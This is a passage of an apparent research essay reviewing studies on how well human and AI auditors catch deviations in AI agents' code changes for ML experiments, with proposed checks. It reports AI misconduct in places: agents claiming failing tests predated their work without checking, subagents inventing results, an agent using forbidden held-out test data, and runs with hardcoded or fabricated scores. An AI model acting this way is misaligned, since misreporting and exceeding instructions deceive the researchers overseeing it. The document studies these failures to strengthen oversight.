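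Edwards and colleagues tested several possible causes with a statistical model of which runs succeeded. They used four measures:

- the number of lines in the expert's solution that differ from the original code, for the effort required
- the number of files in the repository, for its size
- the repository's stars and copies on GitHub, for how familiar the code is
- the paper's citations, for how familiar the research topic is

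Only the number of changed lines had a clear effect on success, which was less likely with larger changes. The numbers of files and citations had no statistically significant effect, and the effect of repository popularity was statistically significant but negligible.

This is fairly weak evidence against the simple version of the explanation. The model compared only 12 repositories, one per task, and several of the agents failed almost everything regardless of the repository. Popularity is also a poor measure of whether a repository follows common practice, since even a famous one can have an odd default. In Trehan and Chopra's projects, problems arose when the instructions or the data differed from the common practice that the agent expected. Researchers could test this directly by reversing a single convention in one repository and checking whether agents that succeed with the original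 fail with the altered version.

Compounding errors, which also occurred in *AutoExperiment*, could explain why agents do worse on longer changes, even if unfamiliarity plays no part. This pattern is mildly good news for auditors, because the extensions with short diffs are the easiest to read and also the ones that agents most often get right.

Edwards and colleagues ran a separate experiment with the benchmark's hints, which gives more evidence about whether agents misunderstand the existing code. A hint might name the function to edit, point to the part of the README that describes the hyperparameters, or give a detail that is hard to find in the repository. With hints, Claude 4.5 Opus in OpenHands succeeded in 62% of runs, up from 42%, and its silent errors fell from 20 to 13. Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 33% to 43%.

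The agent already had access to everything in these hints, so a substantial share of its failures came from not finding or not using that information. Part of the gain for Claude 4.5 Opus came from a single task, in which all five programs crashed without hints and succeeded with them. But in the simpler aider framework, Claude 4.5 Opus did worse with hints, falling from 23% to 13%.

### What newer models still miss

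The best evidence on the strongest recent models comes from ordinary software. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features from real projects. Each feature is a series of two to ten requests, and the agent builds each extension on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, completed 84% of the first requests and 49% of the whole features. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% and 37%. These percentages are not comparable to those from RExBench because the tasks here are much larger. A typical request requires more than 400 lines of changes.

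One result supports premise 3. When an agent got the new feature working, it broke something that had worked before in only 3.3% of cases. Current agents therefore seem good at preserving existing behaviour, at least when the starting code is sound and the project's tests cover it.

Agents are less good at working out what the existing code requires. Wang and colleagues looked at requests where the agent's own tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In a random sample of 60, they traced the first failed expectation to its source. The specification stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the remaining 14, or 23%, it followed from the starting repository.

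Those 14 cases roughly indicate how often the objection to premise 3 applies. In each, the agent understood the instruction well enough to test it but missed something it could have learned only from the unchanged code. With a sample of 60, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 35%, and it covers only failures that passed the agent's own tests. The problem might be worse in research code, which usually has fewer tests and less documentation. In the larger group of cases, agents failed to follow a written specification, and a reviewer with the specification and the diff has a fair chance of noticing that.

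Agents also make claims about the starting code without checking them. In 367 cases, an agent finished a request even though the last test it had run was failing. In 321 of these, it said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had run the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those. A reviewer who reads "this test was already failing" in an agent's summary should treat it as a guess.

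Engineering has become less of an obstacle for agents on research tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help. The papers' original authors rejected both results, mainly because of poor choices of data and experiments. In one project, the agent relied mostly on artificial changes to its datasets and used real changes only in a few final experiments.

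Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure. None involves misreading code, but one still matters for an audit. The agents acknowledged explicit rules at the start, such as how long to explore before settling on an approach, and later ignored them. In an experiment that lasts several days, an agent could forget a requirement of the method in the same way and omit it. The researchers also found five cases in which a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five because it had been instructed to check.

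Agents rarely catch their own earlier mistakes without such an instruction. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents that failed one request went on to the next without noticing the error 95% of the time. They then passed the tests for the new request in 23% of cases, compared with 70% when the previous request had succeeded. Errors left over from earlier requests contributed to 73% of the later failures.

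A researcher who reviews one diff at a time can overlook errors from earlier changes, and this problem grows with the project. Suppose an agent adds a data loader that accidentally leaves out a tenth of the training examples, and the reviewer approves it. When the agent makes its next change, the faulty loader is part of the starting code, so the new diff doesn't show it. Both the agent and the reviewer now also have a reason to trust the loader, because it has already passed a review.

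## What auditors find when they have more than the diff

Human reviewers often miss problems that depend on code outside the diff. An obvious remedy is to also give auditors the whole file around each change, the rest of the repository, the agent's trajectory, or the logs of the run. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with language models as the auditors, because a model can review the same change under several conditions without remembering its earlier reviews. Only one of these experiments compared groups of people, so it is less certain how much human auditors would gain from the same material.

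### From the changed lines to the repository

How much code does a reviewer need to see in order to notice a given problem? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, collected 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects and assembled 1,505 review comments on them. Human reviewers had originally made 391 of these, and language models supplied the other 1,114. At least two software engineers checked each comment and recorded how much context it required:

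| What a reviewer needs to see | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The block of changed lines | 754 | 50% |
| The whole file around it | 518 | 34% |
| Other files, or the pull request's description | 233 | 15% |

If deviations in experiments followed the same pattern, *a*, the share that shows in the diff, would be about half. It could be somewhat higher, since a diff usually has several blocks and some of the 518 comments may need only another block of the same diff. But I expect it to be lower, because the people and models who contributed comments all started from the diff. The 1,505 comments don't include problems in distant files that nobody thought to open. For example, an early-stopping default that the agent should have changed would have been unlikely to make the list.

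Five language models then reviewed the changes. In one condition they saw the changed lines and the pull request's title and description. In two others they also received three pieces of code that a search program had picked from the repository, either for similar wording or for similar meaning. In the last, the model worked as an agent and explored the repository itself. Average recall across the five models was:

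| Extra code | Problems visible in the changed lines | Problems that need the file | Problems that need the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 33% | 31% |
| Three pieces with similar wording | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Three pieces with similar meaning | 39% | 33% | 30% |
| Whatever the agent looked up | 6% | 7% | 7% |

The retrieved code made almost no difference, even for problems that depend on other files. One likely reason is that the search looked for code resembling the change, and a settings file that overrides `epochs: 50` may look nothing like the training script.

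Oddly, reviewers with no extra code found 31% of the problems that supposedly require the repository. Some of those problems could be found from the pull request's description, which every reviewer had, and a model can also guess. The recall figures are probably too high, because all five models were among the six that had generated comments for the collection. The figures therefore partly measure whether a model produces the same comment twice.

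The agents reported far fewer problems, but a larger share of their reports were correct. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision rose from 9% without extra code to 40% as an agent, while its recall fell from 43% to between 10% and 14% (the published figures differ). The other four models had a precision of 10% to 15% as agents and found only 3% to 5% of the problems. If such an auditor's precision were high enough, a researcher could act on most of its reports, but could conclude nothing when it reported no problems. These models date from 2025, and newer agents seem to be more thorough.

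### Choosing the extra code

Retrieved code can help a little if the search is better. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,438 small changes to programs written in Go, each with a human reviewer's comment and the revision that followed. A language model listed possible problems with each change, and a second model rewrote the code in response to each item. The review counted as a success if one of the rewrites was identical to the developer's revision.

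| Code added to the change | Lines added, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8% |
| Random pieces of files from the same commit | 149 | 23.0% |
| The function around the change | 67 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses of the names in the change | 81 | 23.7% |
| Similar code from files in the same commit | 83 | 24.0% |
| The surrounding function and similar code | 149 | 25.6% |
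| All three kinds | 216 | 24.9% |

The human reviewers' own comments led to the right rewrite in only 36.1% of cases, so the best combination closed about a quarter of the gap to that ceiling. Random code accounted for a third of the gain. This may be partly because the model wrote longer lists whenever it had more to read, which gave it more chances to match.

Similar code helped when the model could compare it with the change. In one commit, a new function for deleting test objects called an old version of an interface, while a matching function for creating them, in another file, called the new version. The model noticed the discrepancy only when it saw both functions. More code could also make the review worse. In another case, the model spotted that a function received the label "http" when it should have received "tls", but failed to mention this once Sun and colleagues added definitions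 to the same prompt.

This study measures agreement with one reviewer's revision, including on naming and style, so it is weak evidence of how many faults a reviewer catches. It is more useful for showing which code each search covers. Looking up definitions would expose the mislabelled `load_split("val")`. The search for similar code covers only files that the commit changed, so it would miss an untouched `evaluate.py`. All three searches start from the changed lines, so they don't help with finding omissions.

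### The agent's trajectory

A trajectory can show what the agent believed about the code it left alone, which the final code does not. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. An agent had to add a way of converting data that is only partly valid, and decided to write a separate path alongside the existing one. In a message, it said that the new path would still call the registered functions. A reviewing agent read this, registered a function that always returns an object containing 999, and ran the new path. It got back an object containing 1 because the new path had skipped the registered function.

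That kind of mistake threatens premise 3. The agent had misjudged how its code would interact with code it hadn't changed, and the message contained a specific claim the reviewer could test.

To find out whether this works in general, Luo and colleagues had agents with three different models attempt 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 implementations. Another model compared each implementation with a known solution and listed its problems, 882 in all. Reviewing agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, then looked for these problems. Every reviewer had the diff and the repository. They differed in what else they had:

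| Additional material | Recall, all problems | Recall, problems that explain a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | not reported |
| Full trajectory, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| Full trajectory, with useful evidence picked out first | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Only the messages in the trajectory | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| An organized map of the trajectory | 30.4% | 40.4% |

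The reviewer made the map by reading the trajectory before the code and writing a list of questions, typically eight. Each important question linked an event in the trajectory to a place in the code and proposed a check. Giving reviewers the full trajectory without a map helped much less. They opened only about a tenth of its text, and recall improved in four of the six combinations of coding model and review software.

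Reviewers with the map found more even though they made about as many reports as reviewers without the trajectory (1,994 versus 1,945 across the six combinations). Luo and colleagues don't give precision, so the number of wrong reports is unknown.

The comparison has a more serious weakness. Reviewers with only the diff and the repository had to judge whether the code was right without the task description, which every form of the trajectory included. An auditor of an experiment always has the instruction, or should, so the relevant baseline is the diff, repository and instruction together, and no group had that combination. Knowing the task could account for the whole difference between 23.0% and 25.9%.

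All the reviewers in the other rows had the description, so it can't explain the differences among them. Reviewers who made a map did 4.5 points better than those with the full trajectory, and on problems that explain a failure, they did almost 10 points better than those with the messages. Some of that may be due to effort, since reviewers who made a map processed about three to six times as much text as those with only the diff, and cost $1.13 to $2.06 per review instead of $0.36 to $0.56. The figures for failed tasks are also based on only 51 problems, so 22.9% and 40.4% correspond to roughly 12 and 21 problems.

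Reviewers with the map missed 140 of the 428 matches that reviewers made from the diff and repository alone. Together, the two kinds of review would have found about 40%. Two reviews of the same kind would also find more than one, so this is weak evidence that the trajectory distracts people from the code, but it is a reason to keep the ordinary review.

Even 40% is low. Some of the missing 60% may not be real problems, because a model wrote the list by comparing each implementation with one solution, and a different design could be equally good. When Luo and colleagues tried the same procedure on 100 human-written pull requests, it recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments, which suggests most of the list is reasonable.

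### Logs and records of the run

A log can expose a deviation that happened while the program ran, such as a missing file or a run that the agent discarded. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested an auditing model on projects by two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. For each of four faults, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It saw either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

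| Fault | Paper alone: caught / false alarms | Paper, logs and code: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than guessing on data leakage and metric misuse, with 45.5% and 49.0% of its verdicts correct. With logs and code, these figures rose to 80.0% and 73.5%. The experiment didn't test code without logs, so it can't show how much each contributed. For data leakage, most of the improvement may well have come from the code. The researchers had created many of the leaks themselves by editing the code to include test data in the training data, then altering the logs to match. Such an edit is probably easier to spot than an accidental leak.

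The false alarms would also matter more in practice than in a balanced test. If one project in ten had leakage, then out of 1,000 projects the auditor would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag 198, so 70% of its warnings would be mistaken.

The same study found real deviations that someone reading only the paper could miss. In five of 20 runs, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, used only part of the supplied dataset or invented a new one, and the resulting papers sometimes didn't mention it. Three of those runs reported a test accuracy of 100%. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a model that had learned the true rule would have scored about 80% or 70%. The perfect scores were therefore a sign that something was wrong, but an ordinary researcher wouldn't know in advance what the highest score should be.

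People can benefit from such records too, at least if they have help searching them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code. They took a paper about one of its projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight reviewers had up to an hour each. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the saved records and an audit agent that could search the records and answer questions about them.

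Reviewers with the audit agent found 3.5 of the inserted errors on average. Those without it found 0.25, meaning one person found one error. That's a large difference, even with only eight reviewers. But the reviewers who had the audit agent also had the records, so either could explain the difference. The errors were also in the paper rather than the experiment, so reviewers could catch a misreported number by finding the true value in the records. If the research agent had run the wrong experiment and reported it faithfully, the paper and the records would have agreed, and comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

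How the records are organized also seems to matter. In a second test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems, falsified half of them, and asked auditing models to find the false ones. With DiscoveryAgent's records, the best auditor scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. With only the report, it scored 0.268. Auditors did worse with the less orderly records of the other two systems. In one of these, the agent had used the validation set both to choose its model and to score it. The falsified report left out a warning about this, and all three auditors missed the change because the evidence in the full record was scattered across separate experiments.

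An audit agent also caught a deviation during the protein project. The system had downloaded held-out test data, despite instructions to avoid it, and later used predictions it had stored from that download. The audit agent traced the predictions to the round when the download happened. The researchers went back to the version saved before that round and reran the rest with stricter controls. A diff would probably not have shown where the predictions came from.

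### Scientific code, results and data

Records and reports can agree with each other and still be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this in three studies, with hypotheses and analysis rules published beforehand. In each, the auditing model came from a different company than the model that wrote the code. Two studies also used fixed checks, which are ordinary programs that apply the same rule every time.

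In the study of results, Dong introduced a fault into each of 74 correct scientific calculations. In 49, the report disagreed with the results file or the log. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three. A program that traces every number in the report to its source caught all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 consistent errors. The auditing model caught 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the code implied a value of 1 and the report gave 1,000.

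Deviations in experiments resemble the 25 more than the 49. When `evaluate.py` picks the best checkpoint, the log, the results file and the report all contain the same inflated score. The auditing model's success is encouraging, but the calculations were small enough to do by hand. It couldn't have worked out the correct accuracy of a trained image classifier by reading the code.

On scientific code, the wording of the task made a large difference. The auditor read solutions to single steps of larger research problems, eight times each, and Dong counted a solution as flagged if any of the eight readings objected:

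| Task description | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 88% | 69% |
| The one step that the code should perform | 73% | 36% |

When given the whole problem, the auditor sometimes flagged a program written for one step because it didn't solve the others. An experiment auditor could easily make the same mistake with an instruction such as "extend the method in this paper", by objecting to everything in the paper that the extension leaves out. But some of the flags on "correct" code were probably justified, because the benchmark has contradictory instructions and weak tests.

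Dong's work on ordinary programs suggests a related limit. The first three auditing models missed 57 of 110 faulty programs on every reading. Two other models judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the written specification did not settle what the program should do. No person checked this judgement, but it is consistent with auditors needing a clear statement of the intended method.

The data study used small tables of 120 rows, each with a description of its columns. Half the 280 tables had a fault, such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A checking program written from the descriptions caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables, the auditing model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model was good at spotting values that made no physical sense, such as an average atomic radius far too small for the atoms involved. It caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in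 which the values to be predicted were shuffled, because finding those faults requires comparing many rows. Both faults are realistic in experiments, and the model missed them even when it read all the data.

### Auditing everything

If a diff leaves out too much, an auditor could examine the whole repository instead. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They took 20 software projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, identified 2,457 existing bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and asked agents to find those bugs in the old code.

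When given a simple request to audit the repository, a single agent found 0.6% of the known bugs using Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.9% using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents stopped early, with fewer than 100 reports across all 20 projects. Paina and colleagues then divided the repositories into 740 small groups of files and had a separate agent session examine each group, with access to the rest of the code and a description of the project. Recall rose to 7.9% with Sonnet 5 and 7.6% with Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol, given more time to reason, had the highest recall of any model, at 20.8%.

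That best run cost $1,185, or about $59 per repository, and produced 8,285 reports, about 414 per repository. Of these, 6.7% matched a known bug, and most of the rest were apparently real too. A panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of unmatched reports from nine models, and people who graded some of the reports mostly agreed with the panel. The auditor's problem would therefore be several hundred genuine faults per repository, most of them unrelated to the experiment, rather than false alarms in the usual sense.

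The agents also tended to find different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches for inputs the program should support made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes, and bugs that appear only in a particular environment made up 5% of the reports and 11% of the fixes. This suggests that agents reading a repository are relatively weak at finding omissions and environment problems, which are also the hardest to see in a diff. However, some omissions, such as failing to reset a stored value, made up a larger share of the agents' reports than of the maintainers' fixes.

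PROBE is a harder test than an audit of an experiment because its agents had to look for any bug in projects averaging 57,000 lines. An auditor with an instruction to check against can skip everything the run didn't use and ask a few specific questions, such as which data the score came from. So *s*, the share of deviations that a reviewer would catch in a program written from scratch, is probably well above 1%.

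These results still give some support to the claim that a diff makes an audit easier. Reviewers in the trajectory study found 23% of the problems in about two minutes, starting from a diff and without knowing the task. The best whole-repository audit found a slightly smaller share and cost far more. The problems and projects differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but an agent clearly struggles to decide where to look when it lacks the starting point that a diff provides.

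The costs also favor auditing the starting code once and each diff separately. At the trajectory study's prices, reviewing a night's 100 experiments would cost $36 to $56 with the diff and repository, or $113 to $206 with a map of each trajectory added. The study's tasks typically needed hundreds of lines of new code, so ten-line experiment diffs should be cheaper to review. A thorough audit of the starting code, at something like $59, would add little to the total, though it would still miss most of the bugs.

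### Whether another agent can give the verdict

Deciding whether an implementation is correct is a different task from finding problems in it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. They also asked models to accept or reject finished implementations, without telling the models who wrote them. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

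Dong's auditor did better on scientific code than on ordinary programs that had already passed some tests. On scientific code, with a single reading and the task limited to one step, it flagged 62% of the faulty solutions and 20% of the correct ones, which would give an accuracy of about 71% on an even mixture. On the ordinary programs, with eight readings, it flagged 30% of the faulty ones and 16% of the correct ones, which would give 57%. One explanation is that tests remove the easy errors first and leave the auditor only the subtle ones. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agents usually had tests of their own that passed. Silent deviations have also been through a similar filter, since they produced believable scores.

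Additional material is still not enough for an audit, because somebody has to know which part of it to check. An auditor with the whole repository can in principle see every deviation in the code, so *a* is close to 1 for everything except the environment and the launch command. But *r* then limits what the audit finds. Reviewers in the trajectory study could open any file and still missed 77% of the listed problems, and those with the full trajectory left nine tenths of it unread.

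Agents fix more of their mistakes when they have specific information about a failure. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that an implementation had failed verification, and allowed one attempt at a repair, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When the message included the name of the failed test, they fixed between a quarter and a half.

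## Checks that bring unchanged code into an audit

An auditor can run the existing code before the agent changes anything, then compare how the old and new versions behave. This is the strongest reply to the objection to premise 3, which assumes that an auditor can only read the existing code. The reply doesn't work for a program written from scratch, because there is no earlier behaviour to compare with.

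An auditor could make the comparison with five checks:

1. Rerun the starting code and compare its score with the published one.
2. Run the edited code with the new feature switched off and require the old output.
3. Save the settings actually in force during each run and compare them.
4. Record which items are in each data split and count the overlaps.
5. Score the saved outputs with a separate, fixed evaluation script.

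### Rerunning the starting code

The auditor runs the unedited repository on the machine the agent will use. A score that matches the paper's gives some assurance about the environment and the unchanged code, but not about omissions that matter only in the new experiment. The rerun requires a full training run, unless the trained model has been released, in which case the auditor can run just the evaluation, which takes much less compute. The auditor has to do this only once for each repository and machine.

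The rerun also gives the researcher a better baseline than the published number. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved language models' reasoning. The replicators saw no such improvement, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were well below those in earlier work. An agent's useless edit would also look like an improvement if it were compared with a baseline that was too low.

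Scores vary from one training run to the next, so the auditor needs a rule for what counts as a match. *ReproBridge* used five independent runs and accepted any score within about three standard deviations of their average, or within 1% of it if that was wider. If five runs of the image classifier average 80% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the rule accepts scores from 79.1% to 80.9%. A score reported from the best of ten checkpoints would usually fall outside this range if picking the best added 1.5 points, but not if it added only 0.7, the gain when the checkpoints' errors are strongly correlated.

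A match can also be misleading. It shows that the code still does what it did for the authors, which may not be what their paper describes. If they too reported their best checkpoint, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites research on recommender systems in which flawed evaluation methods spread because later papers copied them. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, warn that a script may rebuild a table from saved numbers instead of rerunning the experiment. In their audit of 36 conference papers, three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair.

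### How often released code reproduces its paper

This first check is useful only if released code usually works. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies that shared both code and data (86%), but only 33% of those that shared data alone. They also cite an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data, which succeeded for 25% of them.

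The best recent evidence comes from *ReproBridge*, where five people, helped by coding agents, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 papers:

| Outcome | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Matched the paper | 70.3% |
| Ran but did not match | 12.5% |
| Could not run because of missing files or faulty code | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 4.4% |

Among the results they could compute, 85% matched. Both figures are probably higher than a researcher would get from an arbitrary repository. The papers were prominent and had public code, the researchers had already excluded six for missing code or files, and the people reproducing them could repair the code. Many papers don't allow the check at all. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

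Agents working alone do worse. In *RECLAIM*, the best of four agents reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) whose authors had released code, data and trained models. *RECLAIM* did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of cost, and nobody tried to reproduce the same papers by hand, so many of the failures may be due to the agents rather than the papers. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, mostly for computing.

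A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against the starting code. In the conference audit, Dong and colleagues report that 68 of 85 unsuccessful checks didn't justify asking the authors for anything. Authors may have good reasons for an incomplete release, such as private data or an experiment that takes too long to run. The researcher still learns from a failed rerun that nobody has confirmed premise 3 for this repository.

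An auditor could look for obvious problems before paying for a rerun. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine-learning papers. At every conference it covered, more than half of the problems were silently wrong set-ups, such as a configuration that differs from the paper's. The best agent read each paper and its code without running anything, at about $1.26 per paper. It exactly identified 25% of the problems reported for recent papers and at least came close on 58%. It was worse at finding late crashes and silently wrong numbers, which often show up only when someone runs the code.

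### Switching the new feature off

If an agent has added label smoothing, setting it to zero should make the program behave like the starting code. With the same random seed, the first hundred training losses should then be equal. The check takes minutes because the auditor doesn't need to finish training.

The check covers changed lines that affect more than they should. It would catch the scheduler line that an agent moved out of the inner loop. An agent's change to a metadata field in RExBench would also have altered part of the experiment's output, even with the new feature off.

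If the agent omitted a required change, this check still passes, because the code it left alone behaves as before. The check doesn't test the new feature either. It can also raise false alarms, for example if the new code draws a random number even when it is switched off, which changes every later draw. Current agents seldom break working features, so the check will usually pass, and the auditor learns little from a pass.

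The reverse comparison, which checks that something changes when the feature is on, as it should, takes just as little effort. This check would have caught the complexity measurement in RExBench that always came out as 0.0, without the auditor having to read the code.

There is little direct evidence on how well these checks work, but successful agents in *RECLAIM* did something similar. When they patched released code, they disclosed the patch and showed that it left the graded computation unchanged. One agent rewrote a scoring program that needed too much memory and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, the same agent replaced a package with a version it hadn't checked, and the auditor disqualified the result.

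### Saving the settings in force

A program can save its resolved configuration, which is the settings in effect after all overrides. Comparing saved configurations takes minutes and reveals overridden values and altered launch commands. If they include library versions, the comparison also covers much of the environment.

The auditor should compare the record with the instruction as well as with earlier runs, because a default that is wrong in two runs won't appear as a difference between them.

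The main weakness is that a program can record only the settings its author thought to include. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an evaluation in which nobody had set the flag that makes a model reason before answering. Reasoning was off by default, so the evaluation ran for four hours on four GPUs and saved answers produced without reasoning under a filename that indicated reasoning was on. Nothing crashed, but the researchers noticed the problem because they had rerun a known baseline the same day and got a rate of 1.1% instead of the earlier 24%. They then scored the old outputs again and got 24.1%, which ruled out the scoring program as the cause.

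*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that frameworks average losses differently by default and so produce different numbers. It recommends recording the type of loss, the version of any benchmark and the categories used.

Few projects keep enough of these records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed systems that automate research and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release random seeds and records of their runs.

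### Counting the items in each split

The auditor saves a short fingerprint of every item in the training, validation and test data, then counts how many fingerprints appear in more than one of the three sets. This takes one pass over the data and doesn't need a GPU. In the mislabelled `data.py`, the overlap between validation and test data would be 100%. Fingerprints should come from each item's content, not its name, because a program can load the same item under two names.

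Simple counts are useful too. If a forecasting program drops an incomplete final batch, the auditor will see 1,536 scored items instead of 1,600. *ReproBridge* describes an image loader that gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. The validation loss was 8.898, against 2.303 in the paper, and fell to 2.288 after an agent sorted the images by their true labels. The agent also added a check that requires 10,000 images in 200 classes before the program will start. Another repository's loader skipped any data it failed to import, so the program could finish and save a plausible results file without loading any data. Requiring a minimum number of items fixed that.

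These checks mostly cover omissions, lines whose effect other code undoes, and outdated data files in the environment. They miss leakage between training and test items that aren't identical, such as two photographs of the same patient. They also miss leakage through preprocessing, such as using the average of the full dataset to rescale the training data.

### Scoring the outputs separately

For the last check, the program saves its predictions and a script that the agent can't edit computes the score. Autoresearch has a fixed scoring file for this purpose. The auditor in *RECLAIM* is a language model that writes its own scoring scripts when the records don't settle a claim. Scoring saved predictions usually takes seconds.

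Scoring the agent's saved predictions with a separate evaluation script can catch mistakes in both the repository's script and the agent's changes to it. This works only if the agent saves the right predictions. If the program keeps only its best checkpoint, for example, nobody can score the final one.

A script that stays the same can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) replayed 4,320 archived runs from a benchmark of agents that edit a database. Comparing the final databases with the correct ones lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected a benchmark of data-processing tasks, which raised an agent's score from 22.66% to 32.51%. Most of the increase came from repairing the evaluation script.

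Such errors don't always cancel out when both runs use the same script. In the database benchmark, the correction lowered one model's score by 9 points more than another's. One precaution is to read a sample of the answers the script marked wrong. *What Broke & Why* recommends this for mathematics, where a script may reject 0.5 because it expects a fraction.

### The label-smoothing example

The image classifier has all the deviations from the earlier example, plus the possibility that the agent reported a two-epoch trial run:

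| Deviation | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Smoothing of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | None reliably |
| 50 epochs overridden by 30 | Saved settings |
| Early stopping left on | Saved settings, if they include function defaults |
| Best checkpoint reported instead of the last | Separate scoring of the final checkpoint |
| New library default for resizing images | Saved library versions, or a rerun on the agent's machine if the effect is large enough |
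| Score from a two-epoch trial | Saved settings |

An auditor won't find any of these by switching the feature off, because setting smoothing to zero and the epochs back to 30 restores the starting code and its old output. Reversing one edit at a time would work better. If the auditor turns smoothing off but leaves `epochs: 50` in the file, the run should be longer than the old one, but it won't be.

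The five checks miss the mistyped value because the agent wrote it directly into `train.py`, and the saved settings may not include it. Reading the diff works better here because the value is plainly visible. A small calculation would also reveal the error. If a prediction gives 0.91 to an image's correct class and 0.01 to each of nine other classes, the loss with smoothing of 0.1 should be about 0.50, but the agent's code gives 0.13.

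Finding some faults requires a person or a model to read the unchanged code. Of the 238 contradictions between papers and code in *ReproBridge*, 41 concern hyperparameters, 40 the data and 51 the evaluation or metric, and the checks might catch some of these. But 96 concern the training objective, the architecture or the training procedure. In one of these, the code squares a distance that the paper does not. A rerun would probably match the paper's results, since they presumably came from the same code, and none of the other checks compares the formula with the text.

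### What audits of this kind have found

In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 research repositories and asked them to beat each paper's published score. One program searched the agents' code for suspicious patterns, such as fixed return values and fallbacks that return a set number. Another looked for evidence of real training, including saved models, enough logged batches and a falling loss. A language model then graded the full log of each run.

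The audit flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's 12-hour runs in a standard agent framework, and 9.4% of GPT-5's. It flagged no runs by either model in the researchers' own framework. The researchers did not estimate how often the audit was wrong, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Both models are now old.

These checks were designed to catch fabricated results. A run with the wrong data split or with early stopping left on still produces a saved model and a falling loss, so it could easily pass them. The scoring also wasn't fully independent of the agent, because the benchmark's script calls an evaluation function that the agent supplies.

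The benchmark also shows why the rerun matters. Before including a repository, workers confirmed that training would start, but not that it reached the published score. GPT-5 beat the published score in 49.0% of its 12-hour runs in the researchers' framework. Some of the starting code might have beaten it without any edits.

*ReproBridge* gives better evidence on accuracy. Agents with four different models tried to reproduce 1,029 results from the released code. Two auditing agents then examined the results that matched, looking for invalid methods such as copying a number from the paper or computing the wrong statistic:

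| Agent's model | Matching results | Codex rejected | Claude rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

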